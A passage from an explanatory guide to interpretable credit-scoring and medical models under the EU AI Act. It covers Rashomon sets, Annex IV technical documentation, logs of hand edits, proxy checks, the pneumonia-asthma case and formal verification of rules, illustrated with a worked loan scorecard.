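The ranking uses Elo, a rating system from chess in which a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91 per cent. Elo depends on how often a model wins and ignores the size of each win, so a lender can't use it to estimate how many extra defaults would follow from choosing a lower-ranked model. *TabArena* also excludes data that change over time and uses inputs with little preparation. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that preparing the inputs more carefully could change the ranking. Scorecard builders do a lot of this preparation when they choose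 bands.

Opaque models have also become stronger. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), tabular foundation models have overtaken boosted trees on small and medium-sized standard benchmarks. TabPFN-3 is a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables. Given labelled cases and new ones, it predicts the outcomes of the new cases without further training. Its strongest version leads every model outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points on *TabArena*, which means an expected win rate of at least 76 per cent against each of them.

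### Whether readability costs accuracy

Mumuni and Mumuni see a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but add that simple models achieve competitive results on simpler problems. By contrast, *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes explainable boosting machines (EBMs) as "completely interpretable" and comparable in accuracy to XGBoost. Billa and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of additive models as strong evidence against the trade-off.

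Much of this disagreement arises because people have different problems and models in mind. On tabular data with a few hundred cases and meaningful inputs, the evidence supports the view that interpretable models need not sacrifice accuracy. With more data and more complicated patterns, the best opaque models are more often the most accurate, although the difference may be too small to affect decisions. An interpretable model that matches XGBoost also no longer necessarily matches the best opaque model available.

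The case against a trade-off between accuracy and readability relies heavily on EBMs, which are among the longest of the readable models. In Krishnamoorthy's results, the much shorter source-disjoint trees scored 2.3 percentage points lower in AUC than an EBM, a larger gap than the one between the EBM and XGBoost. A lender that wants a three-line scorecard therefore has to test that scorecard rather than cite the accuracy of EBMs.

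The trade-off is much harder to avoid for images and free text. An additive model of an image would have a term for each pixel, and Mumuni and Mumuni point out that a single pixel carries no relevant information about the decision.

Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025), in *AI for Regulatory Affairs*, sorted 42,000 Chinese descriptions of medical devices into three risk classes. They used BERT, a language model, to turn each description into 768 numbers. Logistic regression on these numbers was right 82 per cent of the time and XGBoost 86 per cent. They also report 88 per cent for a neural network, but this conflicts with their figures for the separate classes. The network correctly classified 39, 75 and 83 per cent of the devices in the three classes, and overall accuracy can't exceed the highest of these.

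In this case, using logistic regression reduced accuracy without making the model readable. An auditor can see all 768 coefficients, but each applies to a numeric input with no name.

### When a readable model stops being readable

Inputs can lose their meaning in tabular models too. One of Krishnamoorthy's rules for heart disease multiplies a patient's cholesterol by a numerical code for a test result and checks whether the product is at most 628.5. A doctor could recompute this but would struggle to explain what the product represents. Routine data preparation can have a similar effect if a model receives "1.3 standard deviations above average" instead of the 85 per cent utilisation recorded in the file.

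Model length is the more familiar problem. The EBM for the brain-wave data, which has 178 inputs, had 145,155 conditions. But the EBMs in the table needed about 29 conditions per prediction on average, roughly as many as the source-disjoint trees. An EBM may therefore be practical for explaining a single decision even when nobody could review the whole model by hand.

Interactions between inputs quickly make a model longer. Ten inputs can form 45 pairs, and 30 inputs can form 435. If each input has 20 bands, a table for one pair has 400 cells. Once a model includes such a table, the curve for either input alone no longer shows that input's full effect. Overlapping rules cause a similar problem in RuleFit, where Krishnamoorthy notes that 10 to 20 rules may apply to one case, some of them using the same input and pushing the score in opposite directions.

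Each extra level can double the number of leaves in a decision tree, so a tree with 6 levels has up to 64 leaves and one with 12 has up to 4,096. For this reason, Billa and colleagues allowed no more than 6 levels.

A team can set limits like these before training. The lender might allow ten characteristics with five bands each (50 numbers) and at most two interactions. It could also require that staff can find every input in an applicant's file under its ordinary name. To test these limits, it could ask a colleague from another department to score a few files with a draft card and check the results.

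Firm caps are easier to audit than penalties, which discourage complexity without ruling it out. Krishnamoorthy's method allows at most 10 trees, each with up to 12 leaves and 8 levels. Before training starts, a reviewer can calculate that the trees will contain at most 960 conditions (10 × 12 × 8). The fitted models averaged only 72 conditions, including the separate terms. A cap on complexity can also affect how much an outside auditor can establish by querying the model.

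Tighter limits are not always worth the loss in performance. In a stricter version of the method, the separate terms could not share inputs with the trees or with each other. This cut the average from 72 conditions to 61 and lowered the AUC by 1.8 percentage points. Few reviewers would notice 11 fewer conditions, so it makes sense to try several limits and see how much each one lowers performance.

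### Equally accurate models with different rules

Even within strict limits, there are usually many models to choose from. The Rashomon set is the set of different models that predict about equally well on the same data. The name comes from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If L(f) is the error of a model f, and f* is the best model, the set contains every f for which

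L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

Here ε is the extra error that the team will tolerate. A larger ε admits more models, so the team should justify its size.

Suppose the lender builds a second scorecard that replaces months at address with months in the current job. It uses the same bands and weights, and both cards are equally accurate. On the first card, the applicant who had moved 8 months earlier had a default probability of 0.269, so the lender refused the loan. If the same person has been in their current job for six years, the second card adds −0.3 instead of +0.5, which lowers the log-odds from −1.0 to −1.8. This reduces the default probability to 0.142, and the lender approves the loan.

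The first card suggests that people who have just moved are risky, and the second that people who have just changed jobs are. The data don't favour either card. The lender could choose the second if the first refuses too many young people, or choose the card whose input is easier to verify. A large Rashomon set gives the lender more models to choose from, and Rudin argues that it is also more likely to contain a simple one. But the lender can't tell a refused applicant that the data required a rule about moving house.

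Krishnamoorthy found real examples by comparing models trained on different parts of the same data. On a breast cancer dataset, there were 733 pairs in which two different rules identified largely the same patients and changed the score in the same direction. The rules in one pair differed mainly because one used the radius of cell nuclei and the other used their perimeter, which is nearly the same measurement. Of the patients who met either rule, 98 per cent met both.

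In a second test, Krishnamoorthy removed one input at a time, refitted the model and examined ten of the resulting alternatives, five for breast cancer and five for heart disease. None lost more than 0.01 of AUC. Yet the breast cancer alternatives changed how patients ranked by risk, and who was in the highest-risk group, more than most of the heart disease ones did. Models with almost the same accuracy can therefore flag different people. The ten had passed an earlier screening, so they don't show how common this is, and the study did not test whether any of them was fairer.

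A team that searches for a fairer or simpler model should confirm its choice on data it didn't use in the search, because if it tries enough models, one will look accurate and fair by luck. The team should also record the serious alternatives and why it rejected them.

### Mixed designs

Some systems combine a readable part with an opaque one. A lender might use a language model to read bank statements and fill in the inputs for its scorecard. An auditor can still read the scorecard but can't see how the model extracted the inputs, and an extraction error can decide the case just as a wrong moving date can. An applicant with 50 per cent utilisation, no missed payments and three years at the same address should get a probability of default of 0.083. If the language model mistakes a disputed bill for a missed payment, the probability rises to 0.214 and the lender declines the loan.

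The lender can make the extraction checkable by storing the passage behind each value and having staff code a random sample of statements by hand. It also needs a written definition of a missed payment precise enough for two people to apply in the same way. If the language model instead supplies a vague input such as "financial responsibility, 7 out of 10", most of the judgement happens inside the language model, where nobody can read it.

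A language model can also write the rules and then play no part in individual predictions. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to predict medical outcomes. The system gives a language model statistics on each input, along with medical background and suggested cut-offs that the model produced earlier. The model then writes a short program, either a series of if-then branches or a points score. In each later round, it receives examples of the program's errors, including cases that the last change made worse, and makes a small revision. The system keeps every valid version and selects the one that does best on separate validation data.

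The programs were less accurate than existing methods in some of Xu and colleagues' own tests, although the paper describes the results as comparable to the best of those methods. Half the cases in each test set were positive, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. With 3,000 training cases, the programs predicted depression from blood measurements with 56.1 per cent accuracy, against 65.2 for an EBM and 68.8 for LightGBM, another boosted-tree program. On critical-care data, the programs reached 70.5 per cent, the EBM 73.9 and LightGBM 74.9. The programs did better when data were very scarce. With only ten training cases from critical care, they reached 64.1 per cent, against 58.2 for the EBM, the next best method.

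The favourable description relies on the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. On these test sets, a program that always answered yes would get an F1 of 0.667, so the score is misleadingly high for programs that answer yes too often. With 3,000 training cases, the depression programs found 72 per cent of people with depression but correctly cleared only 40 per cent of those without it.

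The choice of language model also affected the rules. Across seven configurations, average F1 on the depression data varied by only 0.028. Yet the programs written with GPT-5.5 found 90 per cent of the people with depression and correctly cleared only 19 per cent of those without it, a much wider gap than in most other configurations. A team using this method should record which language model it used and compare both missed cases and false alarms.

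An auditor can read and run the finished program without the language model. The language model also wrote a comment giving a medical reason for each branch, but the system's automatic checks do not establish whether these comments are correct, so a clinician still has to judge them.

Other designs make only part of a neural network readable. *XNNTab* (2025) extracts readable features from the network and reports accuracy close to that of opaque models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) changes the last step of a tabular foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. On 55 datasets, the modified model's accuracy was within 0.2 per cent of the original's.

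With that design, an auditor could see that a refusal depended mostly on, say, 40 earlier borrowers and check how their loans turned out. But a neural network still determines which borrowers count as similar, so the auditor could not tell from the model why those 40 mattered.

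## Writing the technical documentation

After choosing the scorecard, the lender has to describe it in the technical documentation. Annex IV of the AI Act lists what the documentation must contain. A program can generate some of the contents from a readable model. Other parts require records that the team kept during development, and some are judgements that a person at the lender has to make and defend.

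### Annex IV item by item

The table condenses the European Commission's text of the annex and shows where a lender that builds its own card would get each item. "Model" means the lender can generate the item from the finished card.

| Point | Contents | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Intended purpose, provider, version and its relation to earlier versions | Judgement for the purpose, records for the rest |
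| 1(b)–(e) | Links to other systems, software versions, form of delivery, hardware | Records |
| 1(f) | Pictures of any product that contains the system | Not relevant to a scorecard |
| 1(g)–(h) | User interface and instructions for use | Model for reading a score, judgement for the rest |
| 2(a) | Development steps and outside tools | Records |
| 2(b) | General logic, relevance of the parameters | Model |
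| 2(b) | Design choices, assumptions, optimisation goal, trade-offs | Records and judgement |
| 2(c) | Software architecture and computing resources | Records |
| 2(d) | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the data | Records |
| 2(e) | Assessment of human oversight | Judgement |
| 2(f) | Changes planned in advance | Judgement |
| 2(g) | Tests, metrics, signed and dated reports | Records |
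| 2(h) | Cybersecurity | Records |
| 3 | Accuracy overall and by group, foreseeable harms, required inputs | Records for accuracy, judgement for harms, model for inputs |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit the system | Judgement |
| 5 | Risk management system | Records and judgement |
| 6 | Changes over the system's life | Records |
| 7 | Standards applied, or other solutions | Records |
| 8 | Copy of the EU declaration of conformity | Records |
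| 9 | Monitoring after release | Judgement for the plan, records for its set-up |

The finished scorecard provides the general logic for the documentation, but little else. A script can print the formula, bands and weights whenever the card changes, so that this part of the file matches the current model. The card also helps with points 2(e) and 3, which cover how staff will interpret the output. The appliedAI Institute's *Explainability*, an engineering guide to the Act, suggests explainability methods for this task, but staff with a scorecard can use the points table instead.

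The annex doesn't define the "relevance" of a parameter, so the lender has to choose a measure. The simplest is the gap between an input's highest and lowest contributions, which is 1.9 for missed payments, 1.5 for utilisation and 0.8 for months at address. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes another measure, the average distance between an input's contribution and its mean. This gives 0.42 for missed payments, 0.36 for utilisation and 0.22 for months at address.

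The average depends on who applies. If 95 per cent of applicants had no missed payments and the other 5 per cent had one, missed payments would drop from first place to last, with an average of 0.10, even though the card had not changed. The file should therefore name both the measure and the group of applicants.

The data items need the most record-keeping. The scorecard predicts "default", but its weights don't show whether that means a payment 30 or 90 days late. They also don't show which loans the team excluded, how it treated missing values, or which other models it tried and rejected. If the team didn't record these choices at the time, it may have to guess later.

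Records can't settle judgements such as where to set the threshold. At 0.20, the lender accepts people whose estimated chance of default is as high as one in five, and someone has to explain why that is acceptable. Point 4 requires a similar explanation for the metrics. A lender that reports only the AUC would struggle to give one, because the AUC doesn't depend on the chosen threshold.

If the lender plans to refit the weights every January, it can describe the procedure under point 2(f), set a limit on how far any weight may move, and say which tests the new scorecard must pass. The refit should then not count as a substantial modification.

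The file also needs someone responsible for it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the annex into questions for providers of hiring systems. Several apply equally well to a lender, including how often the provider reviews the file, whether anyone inside the organisation has checked that it is complete, and which parts would need updating if the European Commission used its power to amend the annex.

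### A specimen entry

The following extract shows how part of the file might look for the loan scorecard. All the details are invented.

> [1(a)] Loan card 1.2 estimates the probability that a personal loan applicant will default. Staff must not use it for business loans or to set interest rates. It replaces card 1.1, which had the same inputs and bands. [2(b)] The log-odds of default start at −2.0. The card adds one value each for credit utilisation, missed payments and months at address, then converts the total into a probability. The lender declines applicants above 0.20, which covers 14 of the 27 possible profiles. The attached weights file lists all nine values. On 10,000 later loans, a boosted-tree model with the same approval rate would have avoided 23 more defaults (margin of error 18). The credit committee had set a limit of 30 additional defaults in advance, and it chose the card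 because staff can derive the reasons for a refusal directly from it. The team also rejected an equally accurate card that used months in the current job, because staff could not verify that input. [2(d)] The team trained the card on 40,000 personal loans that the lender granted from 2021 to 2023. Default means a payment more than 90 days late within 24 months. The data include no declined applicants. [3] Young people move often, so the 0.5 added for under 12 months at address may count against them. The lender compares refusal rates by age every quarter. [6] On 4 March 2027, the head of credit risk lowered that value from 0.6 to 0.5 (edit 7).

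A script could write the paragraph on general logic, but people have to write the others, and a reviewer can dispute them. For example, given the margin of error, the boosted-tree model might have avoided as many as 41 more defaults, which is above the committee's limit of 30. A reviewer could reasonably ask why the committee compared only the estimate with the limit.

### Versions, hashes and saved data

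Entries in the technical documentation can become outdated within months. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) offers templates for Annex IV and recommends treating each version of a document as fixed. When something changes, the provider issues a new version and keeps the old one, so an auditor can see what the file contained on the day of a disputed decision.

Technical documentation can use separate templates for data, models and applications that refer to one another. A lender with three models built on the same loan data would then describe that data only once. In one set of interviews, eight of 15 people raised duplication as a problem. The interviews also suggested that developers would log information mainly if software generated it while they worked.

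In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) built software for this purpose and tried it on a logistic regression trained on 1,000 German credit records. While the model trains, the software lists the functions the script calls, the packages installed and the type of computer. It also computes a hash of each data file and of the model's weights. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so changing a single digit produces a different code.

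An auditor can hash the weights file and compare the result with the hash in the documentation. If they match, the auditor has the documented scorecard, although the lender's live system may still be running a different one.

Automatically generated evidence still needs careful checking. In the credit test, the software reported a ratio of 0.818 between the rates for men and women, which passed the threshold of 0.80. Elsewhere the paper gives rates of 27.68 and 35.16 per cent. These have a ratio of 0.787, which would fail, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The software has a field for justifying each threshold. The paper cites a US employment guideline for the 0.80 but gives no source for the much looser threshold of 0.50 that it applies to age. Cilla Ugarte founded the company that maintains the software.

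To make the card reproducible, the lender should also keep the training code, the software version and the random seed, which is the starting number for any random choices the code makes. The seed is of little use without the version. According to the documentation of InterpretML, the package that trains EBMs, a February 2024 release changed the default training method in a way that can alter the learned curves. The description "an EBM with default settings" could therefore fit two different models trained on the same data.

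The lender should save the data split as a list of the loan numbers used for training and testing. A hash can confirm that a list is the original but can't restore a lost one. The city of Amsterdam later could not reproduce the split used for its welfare model. Since loan records are personal data, the lender also needs a rule for how long to keep them.

*Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides checks under the Act into controls, which look at documents and procedures, and tests, which examine data or behaviour. Of its five checks on technical documentation, only the one on performance evidence is a test, and all four checks on record-keeping are controls. An auditor could complete most of this list without comparing the documentation with the model. For a short card, the auditor can easily make that comparison by scoring all 27 profiles from the documented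 table, running the same profiles through the model file and looking for differences.

### A log of hand edits

Saved training code and data won't reproduce a model that somebody changed after training. Such changes are easy to make. InterpretML's official example *Interpretable Classification* uses one command, without retraining, to force an explainable boosting machine's (EBM's) curve for age to rise throughout. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) also adjusts learned curves without retraining, to fit engineers' knowledge of how ground moves in earthquakes.

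Lenders have legal reasons to edit their models. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with seven data scientists, four of them in finance. Two said they had to remove odd patterns from their models because US lenders must explain refusals to applicants, and some of the explanations would have made no sense.

Wang and colleagues built an editor for additive models that saves each edit with a timestamp, an identifier, a message and a copy of the weights. Users must confirm every edit before saving the model. One participant said the edit history would help them write documentation for auditors.

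The editor also shows whom an edit affects. In one case, a model predicted that pneumonia patients over 100 were less likely to die than patients 20 years younger. The researchers and a physician raised the predicted risk for the oldest patients. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, but the edit created two new false alarms among the 28 affected patients, who were disproportionately women.

Edit 7 in the specimen shows what a log should contain. Lowering the value for a recent move from 0.6 to 0.5 changes the decision for one of the 27 profiles, which covers people with utilisation under 30 per cent, one missed payment and less than 12 months at their address. Their probability of default falls from 0.214 to 0.198, so the lender now accepts them. If the three characteristics were independent, about 0.9 per cent of applicants would have this profile.

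The log should include the old and new values, the date, the person responsible, the reason and the profiles affected. The lender must also repeat its tests, because the earlier reports describe a card it no longer uses.

### Inputs that privacy law regulates

A complete list of inputs also helps the lender see which privacy laws may apply. In *Governance by Evidence*, Veskoukis and Kalles (2025) studied how often published decision-tree models use data that these laws regulate. They collected 19,405 records of papers from two bibliographic databases and screened the abstracts with AI. Of these, 8,386 were about decision trees, and 4,686 of those were kept because their industry matched the original search. Only 596 abstracts named inputs that passed the next check, with 1,749 inputs in total.

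A language model sorted the inputs into 13 categories, such as health, financial and location data. It then compared them with passages from 13 EU and US legal frameworks, including the GDPR and HIPAA (the US health privacy law). This produced 9,256 input-law pairs, and the model marked 2,329 as regulated with high confidence.

A human reviewer checked a sample of 1,000 records without seeing the model's answers. Veskoukis and Kalles multiplied the accuracies of the five stages (0.94 × 0.92 × 0.76 × 0.80 × 0.79 = 0.415) and reduced their total to about 967 pairs. Healthcare accounted for more than half.

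The 967 pairs include some inputs more than once, because one diagnosis can count under several laws. A pair also doesn't show that the law applied to the study, since HIPAA, for instance, covers only certain US organisations. The count includes only inputs named in abstracts, and the correction removes false matches but doesn't add missed ones. The count also doesn't measure how many models in use rely on regulated data.

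The task is easier for someone with the actual model, because a scorecard or tree shows every input it uses. The lender could add two columns to its list of inputs, one for the legal category of the data and one for the legal basis for using it.

### Whether two analysts would write the same file

The general logic of a neural network is much harder to document. Researchers sometimes try to explain a network's behaviour by finding a circuit, a subset of its internal connections that seems to produce the behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether different analysts using this method would reach the same conclusion. The test used GPT-2 small, an early language model, which had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with the right name.

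Finding a circuit involves choices, such as how to disable a connection and how to measure the effect. Mahale identified seven such choices, took the options for each from published software and registered the plan in advance. One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Only 7,561 of these produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement for Annex IV about which layers of the network mattered most and how large the circuit was.

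Pairs of these analyses disagreed 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, supported by 41.1 per cent of analyses, attributed the behaviour to a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The second most common, supported by 28.5 per cent, attributed it to a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Mahale proposes that a provider file such a statement only if a large majority of defensible analyses support it. The lowest threshold in the study was 80 per cent.

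Agreeing on one method would only partly reduce the disagreement. The choice of effect measure had the most influence, but 59.4 per cent of pairs still disagreed when all analysts used the same one. Circuit size explained much of the remaining disagreement. Among circuits of equal size, 27.1 per cent of pairs disagreed about the layers alone. The circuits carried some information, because they disagreed less than random circuits of the same size.

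The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale had not yet run a planned replication on a second model. More than half of the combinations produced no statement, and one of the four measures accounted for 52 per cent of the rest. The law doesn't require circuits, so the wording of the statements reflects Mahale's own reading of Annex IV. Still, the result is a good reason to ask any provider that files such an explanation how many other reasonable analyses would support it.

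Two people who read the general logic of a frozen scorecard get the same table, so this problem doesn't arise. Analysts' choices matter earlier, when the team picks one scorecard from the Rashomon set, a decision it can record in the file.

Readers may still disagree about what the table means. Zhang and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended directly on three inputs, and an additive model fitted to those inputs had a typical error of 0.528. When they replaced one input with another closely related to it, the error rose only to 0.539. Anyone could read the curves of either model, but the two models attribute the effect to different inputs.

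In a study by Wang and colleagues, seven data scientists examined the same curve in a loan model and disagreed about whether to edit it. The curve showed the chance of repayment first rising with an applicant's debt relative to income, then levelling off and later falling. Five thought the initial rise made sense, since people with almost no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five would still have removed it, one to simplify the relationship and the other to avoid penalising people without debt. Another was unwilling to change it without asking a finance expert. The group was small, and the researchers had suggested the edit.

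Readers may disagree about the loan card in a similar way. They can all see that it adds 0.5 for a recent move, but one may take this as a sign of unstable finances and another as a stand-in for youth. The lender should document the value as a fact and the explanation as an opinion, along with who holds it and the evidence for it.

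## Inspecting the structure of the model

Once the auditor has the documented points table, they need to find out how it affects applicants. A sensible order is to recompute the scores, trace the inputs, check each curve, look for proxies, and then prove which rules hold for every possible applicant.

### Recomputing the scores and tracing the inputs

The table shows the probability of default for each of the loan scorecard's 27 profiles, with refusals in bold. The last column assumes that the characteristics are independent.

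| Utilisation | Missed payments | Under 12 months at address | 12–60 months | Over 60 months | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 0 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.036 | 24% |
| Under 30% | 1 | 0.198 | 0.130 | 0.100 | 4.5% |
| Under 30% | 2 or more | **0.354** | **0.250** | 0.198 | 1.5% |
| 30–80% | 0 | 0.130 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 40% |
| 30–80% | 1 | **0.310** | **0.214** | 0.168 | 7.5% |
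| 30–80% | 2 or more | **0.500** | **0.378** | **0.310** | 2.5% |
| Over 80% | 0 | **0.269** | 0.182 | 0.142 | 16% |
| Over 80% | 1 | **0.525** | **0.401** | **0.332** | 3% |
| Over 80% | 2 or more | **0.711** | **0.599** | **0.525** | 1% |

The 14 refused profiles cover only about 15 per cent of applicants.

Even a difference in the third decimal place between the results from the lender's model file and those from the documented card needs an explanation, because two profiles have a probability of 0.198, just under the threshold. Suppose the file contains 0.52 for a recent move and the documentation rounds it to 0.5. An applicant with utilisation under 30 per cent, one missed payment and a recent move then has a probability of 0.201, and the lender declines a loan that the documented card would approve.

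For a larger model, the auditor can recompute a sample of cases. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) rebuilt an EBM from its stored tables and matched its predictions on 20 test cases to within a trillionth. Kumar also warns that XGBoost stores the starting value separately from the trees, so leaving it out shifts every score by the same amount. XGBoost also uses 32-bit numbers, so a recomputation at higher precision may not match.

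For each input, the auditor needs to know where the value comes from, when it was recorded, and what the system enters when it is missing. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. In 91 per cent of them, the heart rate was 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded value between 40 and 120, so the model's curve in that range had no data behind it. The researchers discovered this only because the curve looked strange.

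The loan card could have a similar problem. If the lender's system stores a blank moving date as 0 months, the card adds 0.5 as though the applicant had just moved.

### Checking each curve

It helps to write down the expected direction of each effect before looking at the model. On the loan card, risk rises with utilisation and missed payments and falls with time at the same address, as expected.

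The auditor then looks for jumps between adjacent bands. Going from 80 to 81 per cent utilisation adds 0.9 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of default by about 2.5. A difference of one percentage point is unlikely to change the risk that much. The jump comes from using bands, so the auditor should find out how many applicants are close to the boundary between them.

An EBM's curves have many more steps, and it is harder to tell which are real. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death jumped at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues thought the first jump might be real, since many people retire around 65 and their activity and health insurance may change. They found the second harder to explain and suggested retraining on other samples to see whether it persisted. They had already trained the model 100 times on resampled data and used the variation to draw error bars.

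Curves are least reliable where there are few cases. Wang and colleagues describe a model of sepsis risk in children in which risk rose as blood pressure fell below normal, but then dropped at the lowest readings. Only 19 of the 5,000 patients they examined had readings that low. A physician on the team raised the curve there, because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Language models can help find such unreliable regions. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) used GPT-4 to examine a curve from a pneumonia model. The output flagged a fall in risk at high levels of creatinine, which usually indicate worse health, and noted wide confidence intervals there.

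A combination of bands can be rare even when each band is common. About 0.2 per cent of applicants should have high utilisation, two or more missed payments and a recent move. The card gives them a probability of 0.711, but the lender has granted hardly any loans to such applicants, so this figure depends on the assumption that the three effects add up.

Correlated inputs can make an effect appear to go the wrong way. Suppose another version of the card adds 1.5 if utilisation is over 80 per cent this month and subtracts 0.6 if it was over 80 per cent last month. Most people who are over 80 per cent this month were also over it last month, so the card adds a total of 0.9 for them, as before. An auditor who looked only at the second number might conclude that heavy borrowing last month lowers risk. Deleting that number would raise these people's log-odds by 0.6. The auditor should therefore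 add up the effects of closely related inputs before judging any of them.

Interactions can also hide an input's effect. A card might have no points for a recent move but have a table combining months at address with missed payments. If every cell for recent movers contains 0.5, the predictions are the same as if the 0.5 were in the points for months at address, but someone who checked only the single-input points would think that moving had no effect. Van Ness and colleagues describe two remedies. One is purification, which moves whatever an input explains on its own back into that input's curve. The other is to fit the single-input curves first, freeze them, and then fit the interactions to the remaining error.

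Some interactions are genuine, such as the one between age and cancer in the pneumonia model. The age curve gives young people the lowest risk, but the table for age and cancer adds the most risk for the youngest patients with cancer. Krishnamoorthy notes that InterpretML automatically detects only interactions between pairs of inputs, so an effect that depends on three inputs together is missing from the plots unless someone specifies it.

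### The pneumonia model

The best-known case of people finding a dangerous pattern by reading a model also comes from the pneumonia data. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate rule-based system had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

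The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide on admission might have sent these patients home, where they would have been in much more danger. Testing the model's accuracy on similar data would not have exposed the problem, because its predictions were correct for patients who received intensive care.

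The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to correct it for asthma, but they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. They chose logistic regression instead, where they could fix the problem by changing one weight.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with 56 terms on the data. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again seemed to lower the risk of death, and so did chest pain and chronic lung disease, which the original project had not recognised. The researchers suspected the same cause, since these patients may get earlier and more aggressive care.

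A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, explains that the rule-based system had not produced any rules about chest pain or heart disease. But the original project also had a logistic regression that people could read, so either that model had not learned these patterns or nobody questioned them. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, and a false pattern that matched their expectations could easily have gone unnoticed.

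Researchers have since proposed and tried several repairs. The simplest is to set the asthma term to zero. Each term in the additive model averages zero over the training data, so removing one doesn't bias the predictions overall. Wang and colleagues made this edit with a physician in 2022, but they regard it as a cautious first step because asthma may actually raise the risk. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding another input closely correlated with asthma and retraining the model. Asthma on its own would then probably raise the predicted risk. But if the new input described care after admission, doctors would not know its value when deciding whether to admit a patient.

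Removing the asthma input and retraining the model is riskier because wheezing, which is also in the data, might take over part of asthma's effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that curves change when a team adds or removes correlated inputs.

Opaque models can learn such patterns too. *GAM Changer* (2021) reports that XGBoost and a random forest, with AUCs close to the additive model's, had learned the same implausible fall in risk among the oldest patients, although it was harder to see in those models.

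### Searching for proxies

The lender already notes in its technical documentation that the points for a recent move may count against young people, which would make months at address a proxy for age. In the table of 27 profiles, time at the address changes the decision in only three of the nine rows: low utilisation with two or more missed payments, medium utilisation with one, and high utilisation with none. These rows cover 25 per cent of applicants.

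The 0.5 for a recent move changes the decision in just one of them. Applicants with utilisation over 80 per cent and no missed payments are refused if they moved within the last year and approved otherwise. They make up 3.2 per cent of all applicants, and the applicant in the worked example is one of them.

In the other two rows, the lender also declines people in the middle band and approves only those who have stayed for more than five years. The 0.3 reduction for a long stay decides these cases, and someone who left their parents' home two years ago can't qualify for it. An auditor concerned about young people who looked only at the 0.5 would miss this second disadvantage, which affects another 5.4 per cent of applicants.

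If the lender removed months at address without refitting the other weights, it would approve the 3.2 per cent but decline another 3.6 per cent, who now get loans because they have lived at the same address for a long time.

The card can't show whether months at address is a proxy for age, because the correlation between them is in the data. The auditor needs a set of applicants whose ages the lender knows. The auditor can then test how well months at address predicts whether someone is under 25, and how well all three inputs predict it together, since a combination can reveal age even if no single input does. The auditor can also check whether months at address still predicts default among people of the same age. If it doesn't, it was probably a stand-in for age. Comparing error rates between age groups is a further step that requires outcome data.

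### Proving rules for every possible input

The number of profiles grows quickly with the number of characteristics. Ten characteristics with five bands each give about 9.8 million profiles, which a computer can score one by one. Twenty give about 95 trillion, which would take three years to score at a million profiles a second.

Rules are quicker to check in a simple additive model, because the highest possible score is the sum of the highest contributions. If the lender promises never to decline anyone with no missed payments and utilisation of 80 per cent or less, the highest score such an applicant can get is −2.0 + 0 − 0.4 + 0.5 = −1.9, a probability of 0.130, so the promise holds. The lender may also believe that it always declines people with two or more missed payments. The lowest score for these applicants is −2.0 − 0.6 + 1.5 − 0.3 = −1.4, a probability of 0.198, at which the lender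 approves the loan, so this belief is false.

The shortcut no longer gives exact answers when a model has interactions, because the worst value of one input can depend on another. Formal verification still can. Kumar translated trained models into logical formulas and used a solver (a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula) to look for inputs that broke a given rule. The solver either finds such an input or proves that none exists. This works for trees and EBMs because they divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with a constant score.

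The models predicted where the ground had spread sideways in the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. Kumar had data on 7,291 sites and used four inputs: groundwater depth, slope, strength of shaking and distance from a free face, such as a riverbank. There were four rules. The first was that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk. The second was that a model must not predict spreading where the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep. The third ruled out such predictions for sites far from a free face with weak shaking, and the fourth ruled them out for those sites only if the ground was flat. "Constrained" in the table means that training forced some inputs to affect the prediction in only one direction.

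| Model | Accuracy | Rules met |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 82.5% | 0 of 4 |
| XGBoost, three inputs constrained | 69.3% | 1 of 4 |
| EBM | 80.1% | 0 of 4 |
| EBM, shaking constrained | 70.5% | 1 of 4 |
| EBM, all four inputs constrained | 67.2% | 3 of 4 |

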